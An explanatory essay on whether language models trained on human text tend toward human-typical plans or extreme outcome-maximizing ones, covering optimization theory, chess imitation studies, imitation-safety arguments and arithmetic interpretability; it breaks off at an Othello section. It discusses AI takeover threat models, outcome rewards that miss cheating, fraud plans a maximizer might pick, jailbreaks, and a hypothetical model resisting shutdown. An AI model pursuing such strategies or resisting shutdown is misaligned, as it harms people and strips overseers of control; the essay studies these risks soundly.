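# Human-like heuristics in language models and the case against extreme strategies

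## The claim and the two routes to competence

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, computer code and, when connected to other software, actions. Developers first train them on enormous quantities of writing, most of it human. Some AI safety researchers think the models absorb human habits of thought from this training, so that when given a goal they tend to propose plans a person might propose, rather than whatever plan scores highest on the goal. If these researchers are right, there is much less reason to worry that a capable system built this way will pursue a harmless aim by monstrous means, which is an old concern about AI. If they are wrong, the mostly ordinary behaviour of past models is a poor guide to how later ones will behave.

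Suppose the task is to raise the profit of a small grocery shop. One way to make a plan is to recall what capable shopkeepers do, such as dropping products that don't sell, haggling with the dairy, or trying a later closing time. Another is to list a huge number of possible plans, forecast the profit from each, and pick the one with the highest forecast. The two methods would often lead to the same plan, or nearly the same one. They can differ because the second method ranks plans only by profit. Its list would include relabelling expired meat and posting fake reviews of a rival shop, and either plan would be chosen if its forecast were a pound higher than any other. A shopkeeper would probably never think of such a plan, or would reject it for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

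Suppose people given this task would come up with a certain nasty plan once in ten million attempts. A perfect imitator of people would produce it just as rarely. A system that ranks every plan on a list and picks the best would choose it every time, provided that the list includes it and the forecast ranks it first. The system would not choose it if the list contained only ordinary plans, or if the scoring penalised cheating heavily enough.

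In the game of Go, search has produced a move that people would almost never choose. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page describes the program's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, in which it played Move 37, a move with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Two games later, Lee won with an equally improbable move, so rarity alone doesn't prove that a machine chose a move. Move 37 also harmed nobody, and the rules of Go exclude harmful strategies such as bribing the referee.

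### Terms

A *heuristic* is a learned rule or habit, such as "reorder milk when the shelf is half empty", that maps a kind of situation to a response without comparing the outcomes of alternatives. *Search* means generating several candidate actions or plans, evaluating them, and choosing one based on the evaluation. *Look-ahead* only requires a system to represent future states or moves and let them affect its present choice, whether or not it compares many alternatives. A shopkeeper who pictures the Christmas queue and hires a temp is looking ahead, while one who works out the cost of three staffing rotas and picks the cheapest is searching.

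A *human-typical plan* is one to which a good model of human behaviour in that situation assigns substantial probability. An *outcome-maximizing plan* is one that a system chooses because it scores highest on some measure of results, regardless of the means. A plan can be both, because the first term describes how often people would pick it and the second describes why the system picked it. For example, closing an hour later might well be the most profitable option. An *extreme strategy* is a high-scoring plan that people would rarely choose and that overrides norms or other people's interests, such as seizing resources or cheating the test. Move 37 was outcome-maximizing and far from human-typical, but it was not extreme.

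### How a language model comes to produce a plan

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. In *pretraining*, the network processes billions or trillions of examples. For text, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and each error leads to a small adjustment of its internal connections. The result is a *base model*. All later training is called *post-training*. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Sometimes the reward reflects what human judges prefer. In *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, it depends on a check of the result, such as whether code passes a test or a mathematical answer is correct. Training then strengthens whatever outputs led to success, though the check may not cover how the model achieved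 it.

When someone uses the model, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This process is called *sampling*. A one-page plan for the shop takes several hundred draws, and the procedure itself doesn't compare finished plans, although the text can contain a comparison and other software can add one. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities that the imitation-trained model gives to possible actions or plans before any selection based on results.

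So pretraining resembles the route of recalling what people do, and outcome-based reinforcement learning adds some of the other route, though during training rather than when the model chooses. The balance between the two has been shifting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

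### Amortized and direct optimization

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, gave the two routes their most useful technical description. *Direct optimization* computes an answer afresh for each new situation by comparing options. *Amortized optimization* does the expensive work beforehand: training fits a function to a large set of situations paired with good solutions, and from then on the function simply outputs an answer. The name comes from accounting, since the cost of training spreads over all the later uses. For the choice of an action $a$ in a situation $s$, a simplified version of the contrast is

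$$\text{direct:}\quad a^*(s)=\arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

$$\text{amortized:}\quad \phi^*=\arg\min_\phi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(a_i, f_\phi(s_i)\big),\quad\text{then output } f_{\phi^*}(s)$$

Here $U$ scores outcomes, the pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ are the examples, $f_\phi$ is the network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from the example's. The direct optimizer maximizes $U$ when it makes a choice, while the amortized one optimizes only during training, for agreement with the examples.

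Unlimited computing power would make the two differ more. Millidge adds in a later version of the essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, that a direct optimizer would then find the best solution there is, while an amortized one would reach the best possible estimate of which solutions its data implies. Both versions give the example of asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contains no such book, so the most probable output is a guess by people of today at what the book might contain, and a better model would reproduce that guessing more faithfully.

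Millidge concludes from this that amortized systems should become safer as they grow more powerful, if their data gives little weight to unsafe outcomes. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart without limit from anything it did before, but an amortized system is likely to stay near its data, and a more powerful one should fit that data better. The main remaining danger would then be faulty generalization to new situations. The condition about the data may not hold, because human writing contains plenty of fraud and conquest.

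It also matters whose solutions the examples contain. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on some 15 billion evaluations of chess moves by Stockfish, a superhuman program that uses search. Their largest network does no explicit search when it plays, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, though it did not fully match Stockfish. This is a very pure case of amortization, and the judgments being amortized come from an engine.

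In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the move a human would play, whereas engine builders try to find the move that should be played. They first tried to get human-like play by weakening Stockfish, using fifteen versions that each searched to a different depth. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, even fairly weak ones, so reducing the search had not made the engine play more like a weak player. The researchers then trained a set of nine networks, called Maia, on human games and had them pick moves without tree search. Maia predicted human moves much better than the engines did, and each network predicted most accurately for players near the skill level of those it had learned from.

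*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network design both to predict human moves and to play strong chess. Trained on human games, the network matched 57.1% of the moves people made. Trained on games from the engine Leela Chess Zero's own play and used inside that engine, the same design added more than 100 rating points. In chess, then, human-like play seems to depend much more on the training target than on the architecture or the absence of search.

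Real systems tend to mix direct and amortized optimization because each makes up for a weakness of the other. Direct optimization takes an enormous amount of computation. If the shop has 20 possible moves each week, there are $20^{10}$ possible ten-week plans, or about ten trillion. If a learned function suggests only the three most promising moves each week, the number falls to $3^{10}$, or 59,049. If another learned function estimates how well the shop is doing after four weeks, the search can stop there, with only 81 sequences to consider. The part that suggests candidates is the *proposer* and the part that scores them is the *evaluator*. AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37, had both. Its proposer learned first by imitating human experts and then by playing against itself, its evaluator predicted the winner, and a search algorithm used both to choose moves.

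Because such hybrids exist, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on the essay, treats the two kinds of optimization as ends of a spectrum. That seems right for whole systems, but it is still worth asking whether any one component compares options or just outputs an answer.

### People search too

In their review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) report that the field's dominant framework treats human planning as search through a tree of possible actions and their consequences. Nobody can search such a tree exhaustively, so much of the research concerns the shortcuts. The psychology of planning therefore does not support equating "human-like" with heuristics and "machine-like" with search.

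The classic experiment has two stages. A participant picks one of two images, which usually leads to a particular second pair, and the choice from that pair may pay money. If a reward follows an unusual transition, a participant acting from habit repeats the first choice because it came before a reward, while a planner who knows how the transitions work takes into account that this one was unusual. People do a mixture of both, although later studies dispute how cleanly the behaviour separates the two.

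Other experiments show how people keep the search tree small. In one, where the best route ran through a large loss before a gain, participants considered several branches but pruned the unpromising ones, and they broke the problem into subtasks. People also limit how far ahead they look. In plan-until-habit, a scheme that accounts for several of these findings, a person simulates a few steps and then relies on habit to value everything beyond them. AlphaGo similarly uses a learned evaluator to estimate the value of the part of the tree that its search doesn't reach.

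The most complete model in the review covers a game where players try to get four tokens in a row on a 4-by-9 board. It scores a position by a weighted count of patterns on the board, expands the most promising line first, and cuts branches that score badly. It also adds random noise and leaves out some patterns to reproduce human error. Fits to individual players show that experts search deeper than novices and overlook fewer patterns.

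The classic chess studies by Adriaan de Groot, and by William Chase and Herbert Simon, found that masters calculate little more than weaker players and credited their skill mostly to better recognition of good moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) suggests that calculation may matter more among the very strongest players. Carlson took a version of the Maia network from *Chessformer* and trained a small additional network to correct its predictions using Stockfish's evaluations of Maia's 16 most likely moves. For players rated above 3000 in fast online games, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was clearest where the most natural-looking move had a tactical refutation and the player avoided it, as one would expect if the player had calculated. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the predictions improved by less than 1%, but most positions in that band had no engine evaluations, so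 this is weak evidence about how those players think.

People do search, but they consider few candidates, look only modestly far ahead, and rule out whole classes of plans early. The shopkeeper may compare three suppliers carefully and never consider a plan that begins with arson. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, offers a more speculative reason why human plans stay ordinary. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he proposes that people rarely take even the first step of a long plan unless that step already brings them approval, real or imagined. When someone takes a better-paid job to give the money away, listeners don't believe that motive, because they assume the person wanted the money.

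### The four premises

The view that language models will tend to avoid extreme strategies rests on four premises:

1. The competence of language models comes mainly from human data.
2. What they learn from that data is mostly heuristics and dispositions.
3. Plans drawn from these heuristics and dispositions are human-typical.
4. This stays true as systems grow more capable and as developers build them into agents.

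In premise 4, an agent is a model running inside a *scaffold*, which is program code that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and subtasks.

These premises can fail separately. Even if the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues consisted only of heuristics, its play would still derive more from Stockfish than from people, so premise 3 needs premise 1 as well as premise 2. Finding some search inside a language model would count against premise 2 but would not refute premise 3, since people also search. Premise 3 would then depend on which candidates the search covers and what criteria it uses to score them. Premise 4 matters most for safety. It is also the hardest to test, because it is partly about systems that do not exist yet and because a scaffold can add a step that sampling lacks, comparing finished plans by their results.

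Millidge and the proponents of shard theory lean toward the view and expect mainly amortized hybrids. Shard theory describes a trained agent's values as learned influences that particular contexts activate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writings pictured advanced AI as an enormously powerful direct optimizer, leans against the view. Byrnes (2026) also leans against it in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He accepts that today's language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation, but rejects premise 4 because he thinks going far beyond human knowledge requires outcome-driven search.

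## What training on human text makes a model imitate

Even Byrnes accepts that today's language models get most of their ability from imitation. What they imitate is less obvious, because the training text isn't labeled with plans or motives and pretraining scores only next-token predictions.

### From tokens to plans

For a text of $T$ tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss, is

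$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ assigned to the actual next token. A token assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on what happens when somebody acts on the text.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, describes training on human text as turning observations directly into behaviour. When the text shows that the next letter is "a", the base model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context, without any motive to imitate. By contrast, a person who sees a neighbour take up skateboarding learns something about the neighbour, but will only start skateboarding if they have some motive, such as admiring the neighbour.

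Since the text has many writers, it also matters which of them the network copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work this out for an idealised network with unlimited data, where $k$ writers are equally likely to have answered any prompt $x$. The loss is lowest when the network's distribution over answers $y$ is the average of theirs:

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

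A network trained on human text imitates the range of people who might have written it, including rare ones. If three writers in a thousand would answer a prompt with a scam, the network gives the scam a probability of 0.003. Real prompts also contain hints about who is writing, which narrow the range, and later training can narrow it much further, toward a single persona.

A plan is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt is "To make more money, the shop should" and the modelled writers would continue it in only three ways. The first word is "stock" with probability 0.999 and "relabel" with probability 0.001. After "stock" comes "fewer" (0.6) or "cheaper" (0.4), and every later word has probability 1.

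| Plan | Product | Probability | Forecast extra profit per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| stock fewer products | 0.999 × 0.6 | 59.94% | £200 |
| stock cheaper products | 0.999 × 0.4 | 39.96% | £150 |
| relabel expired meat | 0.001 × 1 | 0.1% | £900 |

In 10,000 runs, sampling would give the first plan about 5,994 times, the second 3,996 times and the third 10 times, because drawing each token with the right probability also draws each whole plan with the right probability. The average forecast gain would be about £181. Sampling does not use the last column of the table, whereas a search that ranked the three plans by profit would choose relabelling every time.

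All this assumes that the network has learned the probabilities accurately, but training does much less to correct errors in the rare ones. If the network gave relabelling twice its true probability, the average loss would rise by only about 0.0003 per prompt. If it swapped the probabilities of "fewer" and "cheaper", the loss would rise by about 0.08, some 260 times as much. Extreme strategies are mostly rare in human writing, so their probabilities are among those that training does least to correct.

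### Would a good imitator take over the world?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the worst case, an AI that causes human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. An AI that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and anybody could tell it apart from one. They argue that because training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from humans, anyone who predicts this outcome must carefully justify every step leading to it.

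The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever been able to control all of humanity, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could, and plenty of people have tried to conquer whatever was within reach. A faithful imitator of a would-be emperor would be safe mainly because, like past emperors, it would lack the skill to conquer the world. That protection would shrink if imitators became more skilled than the people they imitate. The point about extinction holds up better, because it concerns what people want.

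Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), concerns a part of the network that directs attention. Predicting people very well may require this part to choose what to compute next. Its choices serve the goal of accurate prediction, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources. On this argument, the part would therefore try to get that control.

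They reply that this part can pursue a goal only by using some model of what its choices do, and that two such models would fit everything that has happened to it. In Model N, a choice affects the current computation but nothing after the prediction comes out. In Model M, a choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models can include a detailed picture of Earth, which the network needs to predict people. Model M also needs a rule for how each possible choice, including those never made, would affect the outside world, and no choice has ever visibly had such an effect. Model N is simpler and explains the past equally well, so this part should adopt Model N, in which it gains nothing from conquest.

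This reply seems sound for training on a fixed body of text. The next token is the same whatever the network computes, so influence over the world would never have improved a prediction. The reply is no longer convincing when a model's outputs change its later inputs. An agent that types a command and then reads the result has seen its choices affect something outside the network, and Model N can't explain that.

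The second argument comes from the AI researcher David Krueger. In Cohen and Hutter's version, "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would". An imitator might find that the simpler rule fits some of the human actions in its data and then follow it, even though the best possible way to guarantee X could involve taking over the world first. Cohen and Hutter answer that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. The network also has to fit all of its data, and a model in which people act optimally in a few special contexts and like people everywhere else is clumsy. Besides, no person has ever planned optimally in this sense. Even an author who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't take over the world to prevent anything from interfering with it.

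Krueger's original post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), is harder to answer than this version. People decide partly by planning, so a good imitator should learn something close to human planning, but probably not an exact copy. Krueger's example is an imitator that misses the limits on how far ahead people plan or how much they want. The data would correct some of these errors. People pass up long-term gains every day, so an imitator that always planned decades ahead would predict them badly. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced algorithm to make any small change that improves the fit. But few texts, if any, record what a grocer did when offered control of the world's food supply, and two imitators that differed only in their response to that offer would have the same loss. Krueger adds that such mistakes may be fairly harmless, and is very unsure how much the problem matters.

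Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a serious extinction risk, because developers train them for competence and not for likeness to humans. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that penalising such an agent for moving away from an imitator's distribution is not a reliable fix.

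### Predicting text can take more skill than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects to the word "imitator" because predicting text can be harder than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer only had to pick the primes and multiply them. A network that reads from left to right receives the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the rest, which is far harder. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a predictor would have to work that out in advance. Yudkowsky also compares the predictor to an actress playing a character who makes mistakes. She has to know which mistakes the character would make, but needn't be prone to them herself.

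Yudkowsky infers that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks trained on it ended up thinking as humans do. Several commenters on the post replied that the second claim doesn't follow, because the difficulty of a task doesn't determine how a network will do it, or how well. Yudkowsky then said he had written the post to answer a narrower idea, that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. The post does refute that idea, because a network that already predicts as well as the best human can still lower its loss by predicting better.

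For plans, though, it matters more that the loss only rewards matching the data. One commenter observed that text manipulating people and taking over the world would be a prediction error, since none of the writers in the data would have produced it. Another replied that this assumes training succeeds in making the system do what it was trained to do. If Yudkowsky is right, a model might have very inhuman skills and still produce ordinary plans, just as the actress still speaks the character's lines. His argument is therefore a bigger problem for premise 2, about what is stored in the network, than for premise 3, about the plans that come out.

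The list of primes does reveal a gap in this defence. A perfect predictor that was given the product would print the factors. Its output would match the data exactly, yet no human could have produced it in that order. Something similar can happen with plans, because people often write about a plan when they already know how it turned out. Suppose a prompt is the start of an article about the one change that doubled a shop's profit. Suppose also that profit doubles 1% of the time after either of the stocking plans in the table and 50% of the time after relabelling. If every successful shopkeeper wrote an honest article, the share about relabelling would be

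$$\frac{0.001\times 0.5}{0.001\times 0.5+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 4.8\%$$

An accurate predictor would therefore suggest relabelling about once in 21 attempts, compared with once in a thousand for the plain prompt. The model does this without comparing outcomes, because the prompt steers it towards attempts that had already produced good results. Real fraudsters seldom write such articles, so the effect would probably be smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Decision Transformer, that uses the same method deliberately. Its users ask for a high score, and it can then perform better than the best example in its training data.

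### Better than the teachers, without search

A setting called *temperature* can also let an imitator outperform its teachers without any information about results. In language models, a temperature of $\tau$ usually means raising each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature near zero nearly always picks the most probable token. At temperature 0.5, the three plans in the table would come up about 69%, 31% and 0.0001% of the time. At temperature 2, relabelling would rise to about 3%.

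Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, an imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its teachers. Its distribution is the average of theirs, so its expected score is the average of their scores. Lowering the temperature works roughly like taking a vote among the teachers. If each teacher often finds the right answer and their mistakes differ, the right answer gets the most votes, and the imitator can outscore them all.

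Researchers tested whether a model can outperform the people it imitates by training small networks on human games from the chess site Lichess. Each network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The data consisted of moves and results written as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. To rate each network, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

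Much of the improvement came from a few positions. For the network with the lowest maximum, the near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote will usually avoid the blunder.

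The researchers suggest that the third network failed to surpass its teachers because its data was less diverse. In common positions, moves varied most in the data capped at a rating of 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. They think a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than error rate. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets and a measure of diversity that leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

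Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the diversity of experts directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional facts, created simulated experts who each got some of them wrong at random, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1. The model can outperform the experts this way only if their errors are independent, and real people share many misconceptions.

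Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can surpass the people who wrote its training text. If people write mostly about what they know, the model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, and so acquire more knowledge than any one person has. It may also combine facts that no single writer knew all of.

Voting favours popular plans over high-scoring ones, so it tends to make plans more human-typical. Low temperature removes an odd, nasty idea that one writer in a thousand would have, just as it removes a blunder. But it makes a vice that most writers share in some situation more frequent. If 60% of landlords' letters invent a reason for keeping the deposit, a model imitating those letters at temperature 0 will invent one every time. Combining knowledge is less reassuring, because it could produce a plan that no individual would have thought of. However,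 nothing in the process favours plans that override other people's interests. Zhang and colleagues say that their results concern the removal of errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Where imitation breaks

The loss constrains a network only on text like its training data. In a new situation, the network may not generalize as a person would. Byrnes's examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Byrnes also points out that much of the training data is fiction or raw data rather than ordinary human behaviour.

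A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post about building AI that imitates people, worries that even perfect imitation might be unsafe in extreme situations, because people might be unsafe in them too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, raise a more specific concern in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives too, including self-preservation. The two positions are compatible. A model that resisted being switched off, as many people would resist being killed, could be a very good imitation and still be dangerous.

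Long tasks bring a further problem because the model has to continue its own text, whereas in pretraining it continued text that people wrote. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gave the example of ChatGPT writing chess analysis in 2023. At some point it would wrongly write that the queen had been captured. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the text no longer resembled anything in the training data, and the model went on as if the statement were true until its moves made no sense.

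Suppose a model slips once in 1,000 steps on average, and each slip ruins every step from there on. A 100-step task will then have about 5 ruined steps on average, and a 400-step task about 70, so a task four times as long has about fourteen times as many ruined steps. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the model never recovers. Another commenter replied that people constantly notice and fix such errors, and that ChatGPT could do the same. The first commenter had tried this and found that it rarely worked. A model that can check and correct its own work will drift much less, so this is more an argument about reliability than a fixed limit on imitation. Even so, a model that is very close to human at each step can end up in a situation that no human would have reached.

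Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, address this problem for a learner that can ask the person it imitates what to do. They prove that the learner needs to ask less and less often, and that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting the whole time, there is a limit on how likely it can become with the learner acting instead. The argument from imitation requires this kind of limit, since the event could be any disaster. But a language model partway through a long task usually has no one to ask, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

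## Whether the network stores many local rules or general algorithms

The loss depends only on the probabilities a network gives to the next token, so a network could compute them in several ways. A model that completes "226 - 68 =" with "158" may have memorised that line. It may use a general algorithm, a single procedure that works for every pair of numbers, such as column subtraction. Or it may use a *bag of heuristics*, many narrow rules that each get part of the problem right and whose outputs combine to give the answer. Some of the most detailed evidence for premise 2, that models learn mostly heuristics and dispositions, comes from experiments on arithmetic and board games. Researchers like these tasks because they know the correct answer to every input and can test a guess about the mechanism thousands of times.

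### How researchers look for a rule

Language models are *transformers*, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then thousands of neurons process each position separately. A neuron is a simple unit that becomes active only for some inputs. When active, it can raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens, which the network finally turns into probabilities.

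Researchers first use *activation patching* to find the components that matter. They run the network on "226 - 68 =" but replace one component's activity with its activity from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changes, the component matters. They then chart when each important neuron is active for every pair of numbers in some range and look for a rule that fits the chart.

The fit could be a coincidence, so they also switch off the neurons that seem to implement a rule (*ablation*). If the rule is real, the network should get worse at the problems the rule covers and stay about as good at the rest. A full account should also predict the network's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets every sum with a carry wrong, whereas a network that uses many local rules should fail in scattered places where those rules are weak.

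### Subtraction by vote

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four base models do arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The problems used the four basic operations on numbers up to 300, each a single token. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network computed the answer. Each operation needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

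The researchers then sorted these neurons by the kind of rule they seemed to follow. Some were active when one of the numbers, or the answer, fell in a certain range. Others responded to a digit pattern, such as a 5 in the tens place, or to a remainder, such as 0 when the answer is divided by 8. A few responded when the two numbers were equal. A neuron counted as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

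One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose two other rules also apply to 226 − 68, one favouring numbers with a 5 in the tens place and one favouring numbers that end in 8. Suppose too that each rule adds 3 to the score of every number it fits, and that the possible answers run from 0 to 999. (The real model has many more rules, of unequal strength.)

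| Possible answers | Rules that fit | Score | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 3 | 9 | 39% |
| 20 numbers, such as 168 and 258 | 2 | 6 | 1.9% |
| 188 numbers, such as 170 and 208 | 1 | 3 | 0.1% |
| the other 791 numbers | 0 | 0 | 0.005% |

Each rule fits at least 31 numbers, so none comes close to identifying 158 on its own. Together, the rules make 158 twenty times as likely as any other answer. If each rule added 5 instead of 3, the probability of 158 would be 87%. Without the tens-place rule, 158, 168 and 178 would tie.

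The ablation results are consistent with this. When the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still contributed to the right answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at the earliest point in training when the model could do arithmetic well.

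The theory did worse at predicting mistakes. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had thought it might fail where too few rules applied. The neurons' combined effect in favor of the correct answer was slightly weaker on the failures. That is at least consistent with a bag of heuristics, but nobody could use the list of rules to predict which sums the model would get wrong.

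Describing a neuron as "active when the answer ends in 8" also doesn't explain how the network works out that the answer ends in 8. The last digit of 226 − 68 depends on both numbers, so some earlier step must have combined them. Neurons in the first layer mark features of single numbers, such as ending in 8. It is much less clear how the network gets from these to features of the answer, and a general algorithm could be responsible for part of that step.

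### Addition by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, think that one is. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, almost the same models, on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the network's internal activity for a number $a$ is close to a linear combination of nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100$$

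Each period $T$ works like a dial that turns once every $T$ numbers. The position of the dial with period 10 gives the last digit, and the dial with period 2 shows whether the number is even. To add two numbers, the network would add their angles. For 36 + 59, the period-10 dial is at 216° for 36 and 324° for 59. These add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, so the answer ends in 5. On the period-100 dial, 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after a method other researchers found in very small transformers trained on a special kind of addition.

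To test the idea, they replaced the network's real activity for a number with the activity their formula predicted. In GPT-J this restored the correct answer nearly as well as the real activity did. They also modelled the most important neurons as waves that rise and fall with the two numbers and their sum, and the modelled neurons achieved about 75% of the real ones' performance. But they could not isolate the algorithm's central step, which combines the two sets of dials. They accept that the Clock may be one method among several, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B.

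The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron whose activity peaks every ten numbers as the sum increases is part of a dial in one account and an "answer ends in 5" rule in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features play a part, but call them a partial view of a more complex mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, a related paper from 2026, explains how models compare quantities with units as a weighted combination of cues, but states that such an account does not uniquely identify the mechanism. The same caution seems right for addition. The neurons clearly matter, but whether they implement many local rules or a general algorithm depends partly on how systematic the unexplained combining step turns out to be.

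In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found something between local rules and a general algorithm. One path approximates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". A parallel path handles only the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Neither path is a complete method of addition, but they divide the work in a more orderly way than a "bag of heuristics" would.

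The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one case the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one that adds 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model can therefore use even a very narrow rule across different kinds of text.

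*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether language models use the same neurons for arithmetic in different formats. In all three Llama models studied, many of the same neurons mattered for symbols, code and word problems, even though the smallest model got 21% of multiplications right as symbols and 73% as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed on it in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. In the largest model, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication.

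The repair is a little less impressive than it sounds because these neurons sit late in the network, where their activity already reflects the answer, so copying that activity partly copies the answer too. The experiment is better evidence that different formats feed into shared neurons than of how those neurons do arithmetic. Naganna and colleagues also took their rule types from Nikankin and colleagues, so their results don't test whether the network uses a bag of heuristics or the clock algorithm.

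### The Othello dispute

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands, which makes the board hard to reconstruct from a list of moves.

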